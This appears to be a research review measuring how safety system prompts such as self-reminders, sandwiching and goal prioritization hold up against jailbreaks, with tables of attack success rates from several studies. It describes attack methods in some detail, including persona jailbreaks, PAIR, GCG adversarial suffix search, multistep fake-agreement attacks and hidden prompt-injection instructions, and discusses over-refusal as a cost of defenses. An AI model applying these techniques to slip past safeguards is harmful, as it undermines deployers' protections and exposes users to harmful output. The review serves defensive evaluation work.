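# How well safety system prompts hold up against adaptive jailbreak attacks

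## Refusal training, safety prompts and how a jailbreak is scored

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT run on large language models, programs that continue a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with fraud. Companies that deploy the models in products often add written rules to every conversation. A safety prompt is any text that a deployer adds to the model's input to make it refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is user input that gets the model to comply with a harmful request anyway.

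If a deployer adds a safety prompt, replays a few hundred known jailbreaks and counts fewer successes than before, the result shows only that these attacks, run this many times and scored by this judge, now work less often on this model. Xie, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders*, reported such a drop, from 67% to 19%, for a short reminder added to that year's ChatGPT. Replaying known jailbreaks does not test the prompt against an attacker who knows about it and writes around it.

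### Two layers in one stream of text

A language model first learns to predict text from a large corpus, which inevitably includes harmful information (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models*). Refusal training comes afterwards. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model harmful requests paired with refusals and adjust its weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) until it is likely to answer such requests with a refusal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate candidate answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. Both methods change the weights, so the model can refuse at run time without being instructed to in the prompt. Too much of this training causes over-refusal, where the model also declines harmless requests (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *Jailbreaking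 and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*).

From here on, this section uses a harmless request in place of a harmful one. Suppose the developer has trained a model to refuse recipes for plum cake, and a user writes, "Give me a recipe for plum cake."

The serving software joins the deployer's rules and the user's message into one sequence: a marker for the deployer's text, the system prompt, a marker for the user's turn, the cake request, and a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model processes the whole sequence as tokens and computes a likely next one. The markers matter only because the model learned in training to give more weight to text behind the deployer's marker. Nothing in the computation enforces the rule the way an operating system stops a program from writing to a file it doesn't own. A safety prompt shifts the probabilities of the model's outputs,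 and the user can shift them back because the user supplies much of the same sequence.

### Where each kind of safety prompt puts its text

| Form | Position | What it might look like for the cake request |
|---|---|---|
| Rule in the system prompt | Before the conversation, behind the deployer's marker | "Never give out recipes for plum cake." |
| Self-reminder | Directly before and directly after the user's message | "Answer responsibly," then the request, then "Remember to answer responsibly." |
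| Sandwiching | After the untrusted text | The request, then the rule about plum cake a second time |
| In-context defense | Before the request, in the form of earlier exchanges | An invented user asks for a forbidden apricot tart and the assistant declines |
| Instruction ranking safety first | In the system prompt or next to the user's message | "Be helpful and be safe. Where the two conflict, safety wins." |
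| Machine-optimized string | A fixed slot, often after the user's message | Tokens that a search program picked, readable or not |

These methods overlap in practice. A deployer can put example refusals inside a system prompt, or rank the model's goals both before and after the user's message. The reasoning behind the methods differs more than their wording. Sandwiching relies on position, since the repeated rule is the last thing the model reads before it answers. The self-reminder relies on framing, because Xie and colleagues noticed that many jailbreaks put the model into a special "mode" and guessed that text around the user's message describing the model as a responsible assistant would work whatever the message said.

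In-context defense gives the model a few examples of refusal and relies on its tendency to continue the pattern. Peng and colleagues describe an attack that exploits the same tendency by filling the context with examples of compliance. The ranking instruction addresses a conflict that remains after training. The model has learned both to follow instructions and to refuse some of them, and many jailbreaks work by strengthening its tendency to follow them.

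Machine-optimized strings come from a search. Robust prompt optimization (RPO), one of the methods that Peng and colleagues review, searches for a defensive suffix using gradients, which measure how the model's output would respond to a change in each token. A related method, directed representation optimization, tunes the safety prompt as numerical vectors rather than words, so a deployer who can reach the model only through a text interface cannot use it.

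### Requests and attempts

Testing any of these requires a list of harmful requests, but some lists include requests that aren't harmful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, reviewed the 160 requests that Chu and colleagues used to compare 17 jailbreak methods. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests filed under political activities, they found one that would clearly break OpenAI's policy if a model answered it, seven that were borderline and two that were plainly allowed. With a list like that, a safety prompt can score better by making the model over-refuse, because refusing the dating question counts as preventing a jailbreak.

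The headline number is the attack success rate (ASR), and it has two meanings that authors do not always keep apart. Per attempt, it is the share of single tries that succeed. Per request, it is the share of requests for which at least one try out of several succeeds. If one try succeeds with probability $p$ and tries are independent, then the chance of at least one success in $K$ tries is

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

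The chance of at least one success grows fast with the number of tries. Even with $p$ at only 1%, it reaches 98% after 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues chose 392 because Huang and colleagues had sampled that many responses per request for their own attack on Llama 2, a model from 2023, while allowing the rival method only one. The reported scores were 89% for their attack and 31% for the rival. Because these scores measure success over different numbers of tries, it is hard to see what one could conclude from the gap between them.

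This report measures the effect of a safety prompt with the survival ratio, which is ASR with the prompt divided by ASR without it, on the same model and attacks. Say a tester sends 200 forbidden cake requests, each wrapped in a jailbreak. If 120 succeed without the safety prompt (60%) and 30 succeed with it (15%), the survival ratio is 0.25, meaning the attacks succeed a quarter as often with the prompt. A ratio of 1 means the prompt had no effect on ASR, and a ratio above 1 means it raised it. The absolute rates still need reporting, because a fall from 4% to 1% also gives 0.25 and may reflect only a handful of responses.

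The survival ratio depends heavily on how many tries the attacker gets. If a hypothetical safety prompt cuts the chance of success per attempt from 10% to 2% for every request, the ratio per attempt is 0.20, which looks excellent. With 50 tries per request, the success rates rise to 99% without the prompt and 64% with it, a ratio of 0.64. At 392 tries, both rates round to 100%, so the score no longer shows any protection, even though the prompt still reduces the chance of success on each attempt by the same amount.

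The probability that a jailbreak succeeds also varies between requests. When Chouldechova and colleagues made Llama 2's sampling more random, the average success rate per attempt stayed near 20% over most settings, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 samples rose. This happened because more requests had gone from practically no chance of success to a small one. How well a safety prompt holds up against a patient attacker therefore depends on how many requests it reduces to zero chance of success, which the average per attempt does not show.

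### Who decides that an attack succeeded

Most studies use an automatic judge to score responses because human review is slow and expensive. According to *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026), the oldest kind looks for stock refusal phrases and counts every other response as a successful jailbreak. An irrelevant response would therefore count as a success. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that a rule-based judge of this kind had a false positive rate of 23% on 100 responses that three experts had labeled with 95% agreement. On the same responses, a small trained classifier missed 74% of the real jailbreaks.

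Later judges are either trained classifiers or general chat models with grading instructions. Mu tested six of them on two human-labeled collections. The best, JADES, splits the request into weighted sub-questions and scores the response on each. For a baking request, these might cover the flour, the oven temperature and the baking time. JADES matched the human verdict on 92% of the 400 responses in one collection, with 6% false positives. The weaker judges relied on a single verdict from a chat model.

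Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) collected 6,642 human labels for *A Coin Flip for Safety* and got a much bleaker result, with four judges performing close to chance. The two findings conflict less than they appear to, because Schwinn's team sent human labelers only responses that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful. This excluded the easy cases, above all plain refusals. Mu saw a milder version of this effect on the collection without refusals, where the precision of one judge (the share of its "harmful" verdicts that people agreed with) fell to 65%. Automatic judges recognize flat refusals well enough but struggle with half-answers. A safety prompt that turns full compliance into hedged, partial compliance would therefore produce more of the responses they struggle to judge.

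One might hope that judge errors cancel when one ASR is divided by another. They don't. For single attempts, Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected score as

$$\text{measured ASR} = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha),$$

where $\alpha$ is the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge catches, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Put in an invented judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%. If a safety prompt cuts true success from 50% to 5%, the judge reports 50% and 14%. The true survival ratio is 0.10 and the measured one 0.28, so the prompt looks much weaker than it is.

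Judge error can also make a defense look more effective than it is. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge* (Gao, 2026) took responses that judges had correctly marked as harmful and added one refusal sentence at the start, leaving the rest unchanged. Three small chat models working as judges then reversed between 39% and 88% of their verdicts, while a trained classifier reversed under 1%. The exact rates are unreliable because the chat models were small and two of the samples had only 16 and 47 responses. Safety prompts plausibly produce this kind of response, since Xie and colleagues observed that their reminder made ChatGPT talk more about its responsibilities as an AI. Suppose a safety prompt changes only the tone of responses, so true success stays at 50%, but the apologetic opening lowers the judge's TPR from 90% to 50%. Measured ASR then falls from 50% to 30%, a survival ratio of 0.6,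 even though the prompt prevented no attacks. How often this happens is unknown, and Schwinn and colleagues say they did not test shifts caused by defenses.

Both Gao and Schwinn and colleagues recommend multiplying the reported ASR by the judge's precision. For a survival ratio, precision has to be measured separately with and without the safety prompt, because precision drops as real successes become rare. In the example with true rates of 50% and 5%, precision is 90% without the prompt and about 32% with it, and using both figures recovers the correct ratio of 0.10. The correction removes false positives but does not account for successes that the judge misses, which can still make the safety prompt look more effective than it is. Reading the doubtful responses by hand remains the better remedy. Xie and colleagues, for example, ran two automatic checks and read the responses on which the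 checks disagreed.

### What the attacker can see, and whether the attack responds to the defense

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish three levels of access. At one level, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients to search for an adversarial suffix, a string that makes compliance more likely when added to a request. The best-known such search, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), looks for a suffix of about 20 tokens over 500 steps, with 512 queries to the model at each step. It scores each candidate by the probability that the model then begins its answer by agreeing.

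An attacker who sees only output probabilities can aim at the same target without gradients. In one method that Yi and colleagues describe, a program changes a few suffix tokens at random and keeps the change if it makes the agreeable first word more probable. At the lowest level of access, the attacker sees just the finished text, like an ordinary user of a commercial assistant. This attacker can only reword the request by hand, sample again, or have a second language model rewrite the request based on each refusal.

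Anyone who has full access to a model and runs it on their own machine writes its system prompt, so they can leave the safety prompt out. They can also attack the refusal training. Yi and colleagues cite an experiment in which fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples made aligned models far easier to jailbreak, within one hour on a single graphics processor. Gradient attacks on a safety prompt are still informative because they test the worst case, and because a suffix found on an open model sometimes works on a closed one.

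Knowing the wording of the safety prompt is separate from having access to the model. Peng and colleagues note that system prompts are prone to leak. Security researchers have long assumed that the attacker knows the system's design, and Nasr and colleagues assume the attacker also has a large computing budget.

A static attack comes from a fixed collection and stays the same whatever the defense. Tests with static attacks take few resources and are repeatable, and they suit a deployer who wants to know whether a new version of a prompt is worse than the old one. But those collections consist of attacks that beat some earlier model, usually without the defense being tested, and an author can tune a safety prompt to stop the attacks in the collection without making it better at stopping others. An adaptive attack is one designed or optimized against the particular defense being tested, for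 example with a loop that proposes, scores and revises candidate attacks.

The line between adaptive and non-adaptive attacks is blurry. An off-the-shelf search program run against the defended model does optimize against it in a weak sense. Nasr and colleagues don't count this as adaptive when the budget is low and the method ignores how the defense works. Their demanding standard seems right for claims of robustness, because a failed attack shows little if nobody tried hard. A successful attack counts regardless of effort, and one adaptive method that works reliably is enough to refute a claim of robustness.

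### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

The user is the adversary in a jailbreak but the victim in a prompt injection, where a third party hides instructions in a web page or email and the model follows them while processing the text for the user. For example, if a user asks for a summary of a baking blog, the blog might contain a hidden instruction to forward the user's address book.

Papers often test defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection under one heading. This is a particular problem for sandwiching, which Nasr and colleagues describe as built mainly against prompt injection, along with Spotlighting (a defense that uses delimiters to mark which text the model should trust). In prompt injection, the trusted instruction is the user's own task, such as summarizing a blog post, and sandwiching repeats that task after the post to remind the model of it. An attacker can get around this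 by presenting the instruction hidden in the post as a necessary step toward the summary, so that the repeated task no longer contradicts it.

To use sandwiching against a jailbreak, the deployer repeats a prohibition after the user's message, which is now the untrusted text. The request directly violates that prohibition, so repeating it might work better or worse than repeating a task. Nasr's team measured sandwiching on AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection against models that use tools, so their success rate doesn't estimate how often users would talk a sandwiched model into giving them the cake recipe.

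## Handwritten safety prompts tested on fixed collections of jailbreaks

In early 2023, ChatGPT users could copy jailbreak prompts written by others from a website called Jailbreak Chat and add their own request at the end. Xie and colleagues took the attacks for their self-reminder study from this site. All four models they tested date from 2023, so the results are outdated. The study is still the place to start because later researchers adopted both its defense and its practice of testing on a ready-made list of attacks.

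### The self-reminder on four models

The site listed 76 prompts. Xie's team set aside two that needed manual editing for every new task, tried the other 74 on ChatGPT without a defense, and kept the 58 that succeeded more than 20% of the time. They combined each with ten harmful instructions to make 580 attacks. Five of the instructions asked for misinformation, such as the supposed benefits of eating glass, and five for what the team called toxic content, such as a phishing email. The reminder is 39 words, 24 before the user's message and 15 after it, and tells the model to be responsible and to produce nothing harmful or misleading. The team ran every test five times.

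| Model | ASR without reminder | ASR with reminder | Survival ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5, March 2023 version) | 67.21% | 19.34% | 0.29 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | 20.00% | 4.65% | 0.23 |
| Llama-2 (13B, chat version) | 14.17% | 4.97% | 0.35 |
| Vicuna (13B) | 86.69% | 69.62% | 0.80 |

These rates are per attempt. Vicuna, whose developers had put little weight on refusal training, gained least from the reminder.

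The GPT-4 row is less impressive than it looks because nearly all the improvement comes from misinformation, where ASR fell from 38% to 9%. On the five toxic instructions, attacks succeeded only 2% of the time without the reminder and never with it. Xie's team concluded that toxic instructions are easier to defend against, which is true of the final rates. But on ChatGPT, the reminder reduced ASR by similar proportions in both categories, from 54% to 14% for toxic content (a survival ratio of 0.26) and from 80% to 24% for misinformation (0.30), so most of the gap between them existed before the reminder.

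The team reports a standard deviation of 0.37 points for ChatGPT's 19.34% and a P value below one in a trillion for the improvement. Both figures come from repeating the same 580 attacks five times, so they measure only the randomness of ChatGPT's sampling. They don't show how well the reminder would work against jailbreak prompts beyond the 58 tested or instructions beyond the ten tested, and that uncertainty is surely much larger.

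The team judged the answers in two ways. It added a request for a marker word to each instruction, so that a compliant answer would contain the word, and it separately asked ChatGPT to classify the answers. Xie, Yi and colleagues, in *Supplementary Information for “Defending ChatGPT against Jailbreak Attack via Self-Reminder”*, checked both methods against 200 hand-labeled answers with the reminder and 200 without. The methods agreed on about 90% of the answers in each condition, and when they agreed, they were right at least 98% of the time. Judge error therefore can't explain much of the drop. The marker word may have made the reminder look slightly more effective. On a sample of attacks, the survival ratio was 0.28 with the marker and 0.34 without it, a difference the team considers insignificant.

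Xie's team also tested each half of the reminder alone on ChatGPT. The text before the user's message protected better than the text after it, and using both protected best. The team published these results as a chart without printed rates, so the size of the differences is hard to determine. The stronger effect of the opening text fits poorly with the rationale for sandwiching, which is that the last words before the answer have the most influence. The team guesses that text at the start works better because many training prompts open by telling the model who it is. They also tried reminders that warned or praised the model. All of them worked, and praise worked slightly better.

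### A defense against personas, tested on personas

Of the 58 prompts, 57 ask ChatGPT to play a character that need not follow the usual rules, and 16 of those add a fictional setting. Xie's team designed the reminder to counter this trick, so this is a fair test of their idea, but it covers hardly any other kinds of jailbreak.

Keeping only prompts that already worked is partly justified, because a prompt that never succeeds can't show whether a defense helps. The filter raised ChatGPT's undefended ASR somewhat. With all 74 prompts, it would have been roughly 53% to 57%, because the 16 rejected prompts each succeeded at most 20% of the time. A bigger problem is that the prompts were selected for beating ChatGPT without the reminder. An attacker who faces the reminder would try the whole list and keep whatever still works.

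Some jailbreak prompts still worked against the reminder. The most effective ones gave very detailed instructions for a specific goal, or forbade the kind of answer that a defended model gives, such as a statement that it is a responsible AI. People wrote these prompts for ordinary ChatGPT, and probably added the prohibitions because its disclaimers annoyed them. Someone who had read the reminder could write the same kind of prohibition specifically against it.

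The team also considered an attacker who knows about the defense. They wrote two versions of an outer layer for a jailbreak, both telling ChatGPT to ignore system instructions outside that layer, and concluded from the results that the reminder is "generally robust" to such attacks. They call the attacks adaptive, which is true in the minimal sense that they were written with the reminder in mind. But nobody revised them after seeing ChatGPT's answers, and two attempts are very few. The team also noticed that the two versions had different success rates despite meaning much the same thing. If wording alone changes the result, an attacker who tries several hundred wordings will probably find one that succeeds more often than either.

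In a side experiment on privacy, the reminder worked much less well against a multistep jailbreak than against a single prompt. The team tried to make ChatGPT reveal email addresses from a public collection of messages from the energy company Enron. With a single jailbreak prompt, the reminder reduced the share of attempts that produced an address from 62.6% to 21.0% for 100 addresses at Enron's own domain. The multistep version had the user set up the jailbreak, inserted an invented reply in which ChatGPT agreed to it, and then asked for the address. The reminder reduced this attack's success rate only from 93.2% to 80.0%, a survival ratio of 0.86. The multistep result was similar for another 100 addresses from outside Enron (88.6% to 78.6%).

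Some of the addresses in these answers were not real. The reminder also had little effect when only correct addresses were counted, lowering the success rate of the multistep attack on Enron addresses from 56.0% to 46.4%. Xie's team suspects that the invented agreement weakens the reminder. This is plausible, and many-shot jailbreaking later took the same idea much further, but the experiment changed several things at once, so the effect of the invented agreement can't be isolated.

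### In-context defense and goal prioritization

Two other safety prompts appeared within weeks of each other in late 2023. In-context defense comes from *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (2023), by Wei, Wang and colleagues, who proposed it alongside an attack that uses examples of compliance instead. The deployer collects a few harmful requests $x_1, \dots, x_k$, sends them to a model with refusal training, and saves the refusals $y_1, \dots, y_k$. When a user later sends a message $x$, the deployer gives the model the sequence

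$$[x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2, \dots, x_k, y_k, x].$$

The method takes little work because the model itself can write the refusals. But the deployer gets these refusals by asking openly for harmful content, so the examples show a model refusing open requests. Jailbreaks usually disguise the request, and a model that follows the examples faithfully might still fail to recognize a disguised request as one to refuse.

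Goal prioritization instructs the model to rank safety above helpfulness. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks Through Goal Prioritization* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports that adding this instruction to ChatGPT's prompt reduced ASR from 66.4% to 3.6%, a survival ratio of 0.05. The 3.6% can't safely be compared with the 19.3% in the self-reminder study, even though the starting rates were almost the same, because the two teams used their own attacks and judging.

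Zhang and colleagues also built the priority into training, which reduced ASR on Llama2-13B from 71.0% to 6.6%. Training still halved ASR when the data contained no jailbreaks, which suggests that a model can learn the priority as a general rule and apply it to attacks that weren't in its training data. Because training changes the model's weights, these results aren't evidence for a safety prompt alone.

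The team concluded more broadly from these experiments that stronger models are both more vulnerable to jailbreaks and easier to steer away from them, because they follow instructions better. If so, safety prompts should become more useful as models improve, but attackers' instructions should also become more effective.

### The self-reminder against automated attacks

*All in How You Ask for It* (Takemoto, 2024) retested the self-reminder on a newer version of GPT-3.5, from November 2023. The test used three kinds of attack on 390 questions, which covered 13 topics that OpenAI's policy prohibited. The first used 24 handwritten jailbreaks per question, taken from a large collection. The other two were automated. In PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), a language model writes an attack, reads the target's answer and revises the attack until a judge model counts the answer as a success.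 Takemoto's own method has the target model repeatedly reword the question in milder language until it answers. Both automated attacks had up to 25 tries per question.

| Attack on GPT-3.5 | ASR without reminder | ASR with reminder | Survival ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten jailbreaks | 51.3% | 35.9% | 0.70 |
| PAIR | 72.8% | 67.2% | 0.92 |
| Takemoto's rewording attack | 81.0% | 75.4% | 0.93 |

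These rates are per request, with 24 or 25 tries each, so the 0.70 for handwritten jailbreaks doesn't contradict the 0.29 per attempt in the original study. The number of tries can't explain why PAIR did so much better than the handwritten jailbreaks, because it was nearly the same for both. Converting the rates back to single tries still leaves a clear gap, with survival ratios of about 0.62 for the handwritten jailbreaks and 0.86 for PAIR. This conversion is crude because it treats the tries as independent and equally likely to succeed.

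Many of the questions Takemoto used are hardly harmful, which makes the results harder to interpret. Chouldechova and colleagues criticized another list for the same problem. When Takemoto asked the questions plainly, 25 times each, GPT-3.5 answered 34.4% of them at least once. It answered almost every question about political lobbying and most requests for legal opinions, but none about fraud or illegal activity.

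With the reminder in place, the handwritten jailbreaks did about as well as plain asking, at roughly 36%, so the reminder removed nearly all of their advantage. It did not make GPT-3.5 noticeably less willing to answer the plain questions. PAIR's advantage over plain asking shrank only from 38 percentage points to about 31.

Takemoto attributes this to the large amount of conspicuous text about roles and rules in handwritten jailbreaks, which the reminder helps the model recognize. The automated attacks contain far less of it. On GPT-3.5, PAIR's successful prompts averaged 20 words longer than the original question, and those of the rewording attack only 2.5 words longer. The explanation fits the self-reminder study well, since nearly all its prompts used personas. However, no experiment separates the effect of such text from the other differences between the attacks.

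Takemoto doesn't specify whether the automated searches were rerun with the reminder or whether the test reused prompts found without it. If it reused them, the figures with the reminder would underestimate what the searches could achieve. Either way, neither method searches for a weakness in the reminder itself, and both bypass it most of the time.

### Broader comparisons in 2025 and 2026

Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger comparison, using their PandaGuard framework to test 19 attacks and nine defenses on 49 models. They took 100 harmful requests from an existing benchmark and counted an attack as successful only if the judge rated the answer 10 out of 10 for harmfulness. Overall, defenses reduced ASR by about a third to a half, giving survival ratios of roughly 0.5 to 0.67.

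That range describes defenses in general. PandaGuard includes the self-reminder, in-context defense and goal prioritization, but also programs that filter suspicious input or paraphrase the user's message before the model reads it. Shen and colleagues give the results for individual defenses only in charts, and they single out the paraphrasing methods, which aren't safety prompts, as especially robust. The benchmark is therefore weak evidence on any particular safety prompt, although it makes the very large reductions of 2023 look unusual.

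It also shows that some models leave little room for improvement. With no added defense, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 had an average attack success rate below 3% across all the attacks, while DeepSeek-R1 and the small Qwen3-1.7B were above 20%. Halving a 3% rate prevents only one or two harmful answers per hundred attempts. These low averages don't mean that the models are safe from a determined attacker, because they combine effective attacks with many that rarely work.

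In the most recent comparison, *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, Hu and Hooi (2026) tested an ordinary safety prompt as a baseline for their own defense. The prompt told the model to refuse harmful, illegal or unethical requests. The attacks disguised 520 harmful requests in four ways. DeepInception places the request inside layers of fiction, CodeChameleon encrypts it within a programming task, ReNeLLM rewrites it and embeds it in another task, and FlipAttack reverses parts of the text. The table gives ASR without and with the safety prompt, as scored by GPT-4o-mini, and the survival ratio in brackets.

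| Attack | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 3 Flash Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInception | 14.6% to 10.7% (0.73) | 28.0% to 22.5% (0.80) | 25.7% to 21.3% (0.83) |
| CodeChameleon | 57.0% to 57.0% (1.00) | 58.0% to 56.8% (0.98) | 5.1% to 4.9% (0.96) |
| ReNeLLM | 27.0% to 25.4% (0.94) | 20.7% to 19.3% (0.93) | 28.5% to 26.7% (0.94) |
| FlipAttack | 30.4% to 28.3% (0.93) | 45.0% to 29.1% (0.65) | 10.3% to 9.7% (0.94) |

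In eight of the twelve cases the survival ratio is above 0.9, so the prompt had very little effect in those cases. All three models already refused all 520 requests when Hu and Hooi asked openly, so a rule to refuse harmful requests may only repeat what the models learned in refusal training, without helping them recognize an encrypted or rewritten request. The prompt worked best against DeepInception, where the harmful request remains readable inside the story, and had no effect on Qwen when the request was encrypted. FlipAttack on Llama doesn't fit this pattern, and it is hard to explain why.

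Hu and Hooi also list a baseline called "Self-Reminder" with much better results, including a reduction in DeepInception's ASR on Gemini from 25.7% to 4.5%. As they describe it, the model writes feedback on its previous answer after each exchange, and the system adds this feedback to later prompts. The original self-reminder involves no feedback, so these results do not confirm the 2023 study's findings on newer models.

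The printed prompt for this baseline is also confusing, because it is identical to the one for the ordinary safety prompt. Identical prompts could hardly have produced such different results, so the feedback step presumably did run, but it is unclear from the published description what the model received. The results are therefore best left out of any estimate for the self-reminder. With that caveat, they are much better on Gemini than on the two smaller models for three of the four attacks, as Zhang and colleagues would have predicted for a model that follows instructions well. The ordinary safety prompt does not show the same advantage on Gemini.

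In-context defense had very uneven results in the same study, on Qwen2.5-7B only. It brought DeepInception's ASR down to 1% and FlipAttack's to 0%, and it cut CodeChameleon's from 57% without a defense to 23%. ReNeLLM's ASR rose from 27% to 43%, a survival ratio of 1.6.

In-context defense appeared to help against ReNeLLM on the study's second measure, which checks answers for refusal phrases. The share of answers without such a phrase fell from 97% to 66%. The examples may have made Qwen refuse more often but answer more fully when it didn't refuse. Or the phrase count may be unreliable, since its list includes "legally", "creativity" and "self-care", which can appear in a helpful answer to a harmful request. Hu and Hooi treat the score from GPT-4o-mini as the main result, and on that score in-context defense made one of the four attacks more effective.

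### What safety prompts cost

Safety prompts take little compute, but they can make a model less useful by lowering the quality of its answers or by causing over-refusal. Xie and colleagues looked mainly at quality, running ChatGPT with and without the self-reminder on twelve standard language tasks, including translation, summarization and judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. Ten of the twelve scores changed by less than two points. The score on one task comparing sentence meanings rose from 79.9 to 82.6, while the score for judging whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither fell from 72.9 to 69.0. The team attributed the drop to the reminder making ChatGPT more cautious and more inclined to choose the neutral option.

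Tasks like these can't reveal much over-refusal, because a model has little reason to refuse to summarize a news article. Xie and colleagues show a few examples of borderline questions, including how to buy a gun legally in California and how to find a surrogate mother. With the reminder, ChatGPT still answered, but put more emphasis on the risks. There are too few examples to estimate a refusal rate.

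More recent measurements have the same gap. Hu and Hooi tested their ordinary safety prompt on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems. Llama 3.1 lost the most, 2.4 percentage points on MMLU, while Gemini's scores changed by at most 0.2 points. Shen and colleagues used AlpacaEval, which has a judge compare answers to everyday instructions. They found that some defenses lowered output quality by up to 25%, and that stronger defenses tended to lower it more. They don't attribute the 25% loss to any safety prompt, and the defense whose quality loss they single out has the model check text for harm.

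Neither team measured how often a handwritten safety prompt makes a model refuse harmless requests. The closest figures are for Hu and Hooi's own defense, which classifies each message and adds a matching rule to the system prompt if the message resembles an earlier attack. They tested it with Qwen2.5-7B on XSTest, a set of safe questions that contain alarming words. Over-refusal was 3.6% when the defense had no stored rules, the same as for the model alone, and 9.6% after it had collected rules from all four attacks. Hu and Hooi attribute the increase to the classifier, which mistook phrases like "kill a process" for attacks. A fixed safety prompt has no classifier and applies to every message, so its over-refusal could be lower or higher.

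The lack of an over-refusal measurement also makes the protection harder to judge, because over-refusal lowers ASR. Good scores on exam questions show that the model doesn't refuse everything, but it may still refuse many harmless questions in areas that matter to a deployer, such as medicines or computer security.

### Protection against copied attacks

People copy jailbreaks, and old ones keep working. PandaGuard's attacks include AIM, a role-playing template from Jailbreak Chat, the site that supplied the prompts for the self-reminder study. Two years later, AIM still had an average ASR of 15% across the 49 models, second only to an automated search. If a safety prompt of a few dozen words stops AIM, it blocks an attack that any curious user can find and paste. Replaying a collection of known jailbreaks is the right way to check whether a prompt does this.

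Each check also needs to test the model without the safety prompt, because jailbreak success rates change as the model is updated. Takemoto ran the same handwritten jailbreaks on three versions of GPT-3.5 without any reminder. They succeeded on 77.2% of the questions in the March 2023 version, 66.1% in the June version and 51.3% in the November version. Those eight months of updates by OpenAI cut the success rate by about the same proportion as the self-reminder then cut it further. The rewording attack's success rate stayed above 80% on all three versions, so the falling rate for the old prompts doesn't show that GPT-3.5 had become harder to jailbreak in general.

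Even against copied attacks, a low ASR per attempt protects less than it seems to. Suppose a user tries the same harmful instruction ten times, each time with one of the 58 prompts picked at random. Based on the original data for ChatGPT, the chance of at least one success with the reminder in place is 58% for the instruction with the lowest ASR and 97% for the one with the highest. Without the reminder, the chance is at least 98% for every instruction. The reminder would therefore stop many users who try once and give up, but only some of those who try ten times. None of these users would need to write a jailbreak or know that the reminder was there.

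## Adversarial suffixes that transfer between models

Adversarial suffixes are strings, usually gibberish, that a program generates and that users can copy onto the end of a request to jailbreak a model. Researchers call a suffix universal if it works for many requests, and transferable if it works on a model other than the ones the program optimized it on. If a suffix is both, an attacker can find it using an open model and then use it on a commercial assistant without seeing the assistant's weights or safety prompt.

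### What the search optimizes

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which most later work on suffixes builds on. GCG searches for a suffix that makes the model start its reply by agreeing, rather than targeting the harmful answer itself, because a model that has begun by agreeing usually carries on. For the forbidden cake request, the target opening might be "Sure, here is a recipe for plum cake." The target repeats the request because a search for "Sure" alone could succeed with a suffix that changes the subject, for example by asking for a joke.

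Let $s$ be the suffix, $x_j$ a harmful request and $y_j$ the agreeable opening for that request. For each model $m$, let $b_m$ be all the text before the user's message, including any system prompt, and $e_m$ the text after it. The search tries to minimize

$$L(s) = -\sum_m \sum_j \log p_m\left(y_j \mid b_m, x_j, s, e_m\right),$$

where $p_m$ is the probability that model $m$ produces the whole opening. The sum over requests pushes the search toward a universal suffix, and the sum over models toward a transferable one. A safety prompt is part of $b_m$, and the second half of a self-reminder is part of $e_m$. The attacker can't change either of them, but if they are present during the search, the program looks for a suffix that works in spite of them.

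Because tokens are discrete, the program can't adjust a suffix gradually, so it replaces one token at a time. It uses the gradient to estimate which replacements would reduce $L$, calculates $L$ exactly for a sample of them, keeps the best one and repeats. On the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, Zou's team optimized one suffix on 25 requests. It worked for 88% of those requests and for 84% of 100 new ones. A suffix optimized on Vicuna worked for 98% of the new requests.

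### The dispute over transfer

The transfer results attracted more attention because they concerned commercial products. Zou and colleagues optimized suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of open models, and tested them on 388 harmful requests. The middle column of figures below gives results for a single suffix, and the last column counts a request as a success if any of four suffixes worked.

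| Target model (2023) | Request alone | One suffix | Any of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

PaLM-2's figures favor the attack because the team sampled eight answers and counted a success if any of them complied. All of these models are long out of date, and the results were uneven even in 2023. The team suggested that success rates were high on OpenAI's models partly because Vicuna, the source model for the suffixes, had been trained on ChatGPT's answers.

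Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested transfer to 13 open models by measuring how many percentage points a suffix added to the share of harmful answers. Suffixes optimized on the original study's source models added nothing on average for Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B or one version of Starling, all of which were trained on preferences between answers as well as on examples. Suffixes optimized on one preference-trained model did not transfer reliably to others either, even between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2.

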